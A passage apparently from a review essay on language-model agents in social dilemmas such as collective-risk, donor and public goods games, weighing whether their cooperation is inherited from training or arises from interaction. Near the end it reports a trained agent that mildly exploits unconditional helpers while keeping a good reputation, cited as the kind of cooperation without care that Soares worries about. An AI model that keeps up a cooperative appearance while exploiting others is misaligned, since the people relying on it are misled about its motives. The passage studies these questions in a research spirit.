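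If the players split the target equally, each contributes 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 with probability 1 − *p*, which is worth 36 on average when *p* is 0.1 and 4 when it is 0.9. The target is worth reaching only when the risk exceeds one half. When *p* is zero, contributing leaves the player with less and helps nobody, so neither selfishness nor concern for the group can explain why a player would contribute.

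Huynh and colleagues ran copies of five models at 11 levels of risk. At every positive level, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite contributed about an equal share, and Grok 4.20 contributed nearly everything it had. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk. People behaved differently in the original experiment, where groups reached the target in half of the games at 90% risk and in none at 10%.

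The original prompt gave agents no goal, but it referred to the pool as a "climate account", stated that the group "must" reach the target, and contained two hints at an equal split. The researchers therefore tested a neutrally worded version, and another that also told agents that only their own final cash payoff mattered. The table shows the average contribution per agent, out of 40 units.

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, neutral words | No risk, selfish goal | 10% risk, selfish goal | 90% risk, selfish goal |
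|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

The selfish goal eliminated nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's pointless giving, but they still contributed an equal share at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. A player who strongly wants to avoid losing everything might reasonably contribute at 10%, so the contributions at zero risk are clearer evidence. Ignorance doesn't explain the pattern, because in separate prompts Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which plan earned more at each level of risk, but then contributed about the same at every level.

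The title *Cooperation Without Adaptation* is a slight overstatement, because the models did respond to their partners. When Huynh and colleagues had one model play with five scripted players, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in what four of the models contributed, and the level of risk explained at most 5%. Once the target was out of reach, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna practically stopped contributing, while Qwen and Grok wasted another 12.1 and 11.1 units per game, respectively.

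Teo reached a similar conclusion from public goods games with Qwen 2.5 models. The models' contributions rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round, depending on model size, while people's had fallen by 0.91. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed more when the prompt described a game with no fixed end, which is consistent with theory, but it almost always ignored an announced last round. Teo concludes that these models retrieve a level of cooperation that suits the kind of game and then keep to it, instead of working out a response each round.

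When every player is a copy of the same model, flat or rising contributions are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Huynh and colleagues point out, agents that respond to each other and agents that follow a fixed rule can produce the same record. Teo's results suggest that the largest model can respond. When told the average contribution of the rest of the group, it gave about 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token in that average, which is within the human range. The 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.1 to 0.2 more. The finding may not extend to stronger systems, since Gemini 3 Pro always defected in a known last round.

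### What interaction adds

What the models inherited from training was not enough by itself to sustain cooperation, because cooperation changed when only the rules of interaction did. Six models that never helped without gossip mostly helped with it, and cooperation among Ren and colleagues' agents rose from 9% to 93% when they had reputations and could choose their partners.

The donor game offers weaker evidence of the same kind. Claude's and Gemini's agents did worse when they had a shorter record of past gifts, but the length of the record would not have affected agents with a fixed habit of giving. Claude's five runs also ended very differently, although the weights and prompts were identical. But the runs began with different strategies, randomly sampled from what the model had learned, so the results are consistent with training setting the likely starting strategies and interaction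 magnifying the differences between them.

Selection can act on inherited habits too. Huynh and colleagues used their measured payoffs to simulate populations in which agents copy models that earn more. When the population had only six agents, all sharing one pool, selection favoured Qwen3-235B, which usually contributed 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the tenth.

For example, if five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and one Qwen agent contributes 18, the pool stops at 118, 2 units short of the target. With a 90% risk of losing what they kept, the Qwen agent can expect to end up with 2.2 units (a tenth of 22) and the others with 2. If the Qwen agent had contributed 2 more units, everyone would have kept 20. By holding them back, it greatly reduced everyone's expected payoff, including its own, but it still expects more than any other agent in the group.

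In a population of 30, agents draw their five partners at random, so a Gemini agent meets the same Qwen agent in only 5 of every 29 games. It keeps 20 units in the rest and averages about 16.9, so Gemini's habit spreads instead. In the simulations, populations of 30 did favour Gemini at moderate and high risk. Neither model had worked out a strategy for the population it was in, and the same two habits succeeded or failed depending on the population's size.

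### Before and after post-training

A model can inherit cooperation first from its pretraining text and then from post-training. Willis and colleagues, like Li and Shirado, suspected that post-training makes models generous. To test this, researchers need to run the same games with a base model and with the assistant trained from it.

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares base and post-trained models from seven families in seven social dilemmas. Each family included a base model, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and a version then trained further on preferences or rewards. In the six games with two possible moves, showing a model more past rounds lowered cooperation in every post-trained version, and in six of the seven families the drop was larger than in the base model. With a long history, post-trained models cooperated less on average than base models in each of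 those games. They also reduced their cooperation more steeply as it required a larger sacrifice or brought less benefit, or as defection became more tempting.

*How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) examines the inner workings of one model, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, by measuring which answer it leans towards at each layer. In a prisoner's dilemma, the base model's leaning towards cooperation passed 0.60 by layer 13, peaked near 0.99 at layers 27 and 28, and remained in its final answer. The instruction-tuned version turned back towards defection in the last layer. This suggests that post-training restrained a cooperative tendency the model had already learned from text.

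Teo found the opposite with Qwen 2.5. The instruction-tuned models opened with larger contributions than the base models and settled at a slightly higher level. Instruction tuning affected the opening move more than any other setting in the experiment. Both sets of findings could hold, because an assistant could be more generous on its first move and less so once it has a long record to react to. The model families and games also differ. Still, post-training evidently doesn't push all models in the same direction.

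Comparing finished models can't show whether cooperation is inherited or emergent. In *M-CARE* (2026), Mistral 7B and EXAONE 3.5 8B cooperated with each partner in every round of ten matches, while Llama 3.1 8B reached mutual cooperation in 52.8% of rounds, and one player betrayed the other in 35.8%. The researchers doubt that human feedback alone produces the tendency to cooperate, but acknowledge that isolating its contribution would require comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model.

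A cooperative base model gives the reply to Soares limited support, because it means that human text alone can make a model answer cooperatively. But a base model continues text plausibly, and "cooperate" may simply be a common next word in writing about the prisoner's dilemma. Liu and colleagues found that models were more sensitive to costs after post-training, which looks more like weighing options, but these models also cooperated less.

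### What the agents were asked to want

A prompt can produce cooperation by asking for it, or hide an inherited tendency by asking for selfishness. The experiments differ widely on this.

| Experiment | Goal that the researchers gave the agents | Could an instruction explain the cooperation? |
|---|---|---|
| Vallinder and Hughes, donor game | Finish with as many units as possible; the better half survive | No |
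| Zhu and colleagues, gossip | Maximise own payoff | No, though the prompt explains what a good record is for |
| Ren and colleagues, reputation and ties | Ten agents selfish, ten altruistic or community-minded | Partly |
| *CoopEval* | Maximise own payoff | No |
| Piatti and colleagues, shared lake | Maximise long-run income | No, except in the test with a greedy newcomer |
| Willis and colleagues, written strategies | Be aggressive, cooperative or neutral | Not for the neutral strategies |
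| Faulkner and colleagues, elected leaders | Candidates range from altruistic to competitive; voters neutral | Yes, for the candidates' plans |
| Li and Shirado, one-shot games | None | No |
| Huynh and colleagues, collective risk | None in the original prompt; own cash payoff in one version | Partly, because the group "must" reach the target |

Cooperation is least likely to result from instructions when a model has been given a selfish goal. It may still be either emergent or inherited, and a model that follows the goal closely will look less generous than it would with no goal. It is therefore risky to compare cooperation rates across experiments that set different goals. GPT-4o cooperated in 95% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas when Li and Shirado gave it no goal, but it gave little in a donor game where it was told to end up rich.

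Huynh and colleagues measured the effect of a goal by comparing prompts that differ only in whether they state one. Adding the goal cut Claude Haiku 4.5's contribution at zero risk from 18.0 to 0.3 but barely changed it at 10% and 90% risk. They tried only one phrasing, and they didn't try a goal of helping the group. An agent that cared about the group would also stop contributing to a useless pool, so if Claude had stopped under that goal too, we would know that it needed a goal but not a selfish one.

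### Games the models have met before

A model may also play well because it recognises the game. Vallinder and Hughes's prompt never names the donor game, but "donor", "recipient" and "endowment" would be strong clues for a model trained on text about such experiments.

Changing the wording of the prompt is one way to test for this. When a neutral prompt in the collective-risk experiment removed the game's name and the climate story, the contributions of all the models except Grok 4.20 stayed about the same at 10% and 90% risk. Deleting the hints at an equal split didn't lower any model's contribution, and Qwen's rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units. Gemini could still work out the equal share from the target and the number of players. The models that wrote strategies for Willis and colleagues also used game theory when a story disguised the prisoner's dilemma. Models therefore seem to recognise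 a game's structure whatever it is called.

A harder test keeps the familiar form of a game but changes a number so that the usual answer becomes wrong. In the zero-risk version of the climate game, four of the five models paid to prevent a catastrophe that could not happen, which suggests that they were following a pattern they associate with such games. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, did not. An equivalent test for the donor game would make gifts worthless to the recipient, or tell donors that nobody will ever see their record. If Claude's agents kept giving as before, their success in the ten-generation experiment would look much more like habit.

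### Learning reputation without human text

Agents trained without any text are a useful comparison because whatever cooperation they show can't come from human writing. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained groups of ten such agents. Each agent is a set of small neural networks trained by reward. It keeps a private score from −1 to 1 for every other agent, starting at 0, and isn't told that a high score is good. It shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. One part combines the neighbours' opinions, another updates a partner's score after a game, and a third decides whether to help.

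These agents learned to score one another and to cooperate at the same time, in a donor game where the donor gives up 0.3 for the recipient to gain 0.5. Agents trained by a standard method without the reputation components learned to defect, even in an easier version where the donor gave up only 0.1. Cooperation dropped noticeably when the researchers removed opinion sharing, and it never arose when they removed learning from direct experience.

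In a fully connected network, the norm that emerged was strange: agents tended to defect against partners they had previously cooperated with, and to cooperate with those they had defected against. This is closer to taking turns than to the leading eight norms, under which a player helps those in good standing. In a network with a few well-connected hubs, the hubs learned something similar, while agents at the edges cooperated almost always. Soares's claim that a different mind would fill in the details of niceness differently fits these agents well. It fits language models less well, since nearly all the models that Pires and colleagues tested as judges approved of helping people in good standing and mostly condemned refusing to help them, much as people do.

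Song and colleagues train their agents on rewards in the game, but they also penalise an agent whose opinions stray from the average of its neighbours' opinions, which pushes the group towards a shared norm. Their claim that the agents learn entirely from rewards in the game is therefore overstated. The agents may also meet the same partners again, so some of the cooperation is probably direct reciprocity.

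*The Reciprocity Gradient* studies a single learner among fixed opponents who already follow a norm, such as simple standing or stern judging, that the learner doesn't know in advance. Learning is hard because an act changes the learner's reputation, which changes how several others treat it, and their choices affect further reputations before any reward comes back. The learner estimates how each opponent behaves, then traces the effect of its own choices through this chain. In one test it earned 99% of what full cooperation would give. Standard learning methods settled on almost never helping.

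Only the paper's result without repeat encounters bears on indirect reciprocity. When each pair met only once in each role, the learner's earnings fell to 79% of the reference, and it stopped using its own gossip purposefully, although it still chose whom to help based on reputation. The paper also describes earlier experiments by Anastassacos and colleagues in which learning agents could not develop cooperation from scratch without either some players with fixed strategies or an extra reward.

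Reputation-based cooperation can therefore arise from payoffs alone, but only with learning methods built for the purpose and some help. Language model agents cooperate this way in their first game, without weight updates. They almost certainly draw on what people have written about reputation, which supports the reply to Soares as far as knowledge of norms is concerned.

### Cooperation that pays and care for others

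An agent may help others because it gets back more than it gives up, or because it cares about them. Care would show in help that brings the agent nothing in return, and that help should depend on how much the recipient gains. Most of the experiments measure help without separating these two motives.

There is good evidence that agents cooperate when it benefits them. In Zhu and colleagues' donor game, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode and o4-mini cooperated when gossip gave their reputations value, and practically stopped when the prompt told them that future payoffs counted for little. Similarly, one of Song and colleagues' agents, playing with a mixture of partners, cooperated reliably with those who would punish a bad reputation and slightly less with two who helped everyone regardless. The researchers interpret this as mild exploitation, limited because news of outright defection would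 have spread. Such an agent has a good reputation but no evident concern for anyone, which is the possibility Soares describes.

Some models give when they can expect nothing back. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, models gave between 28% and 50% to a partner who had no say, and Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the known last round of Affonso's games. Care for others would explain this, but so would a habit of choosing the even split, the most obvious answer in many games. Huynh and colleagues consider that habit a possible explanation of their results. The climate game shows why it matters, because counting contributions would make models look generous even when their giving did no good. Some models contributed at zero risk, when this brought no return and helped nobody. At 10% risk, groups that reached the target left each member with 20 units, whereas contributing nothing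 would have left them with 36 on average.

In a better test of care, giving would always take 1 unit from the donor and bring nothing back, while the recipient's gain would vary between 0, 1 and 5 units. A selfish agent should never give, an agent with a fixed habit should give equally often in all three cases, and an agent that cares should give most when the gain is 5 and never when it is 0. Huynh and colleagues cite earlier work in which contributions to a public good could stay the same even when the good returned nothing, which fits habit better than care.

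Soares's worry about reflection is harder to test. GPT-4o contributed far less often when Li and Shirado made it write out its reasoning first, which resembles his example of an AI that uses game theory to argue itself out of kindness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's behavior barely changed with extended thinking, so the effect isn't general. Both models were reconsidering a single move, with their weights fixed. Soares is concerned with a system that can revise its own motives, which agents in these games can't do.
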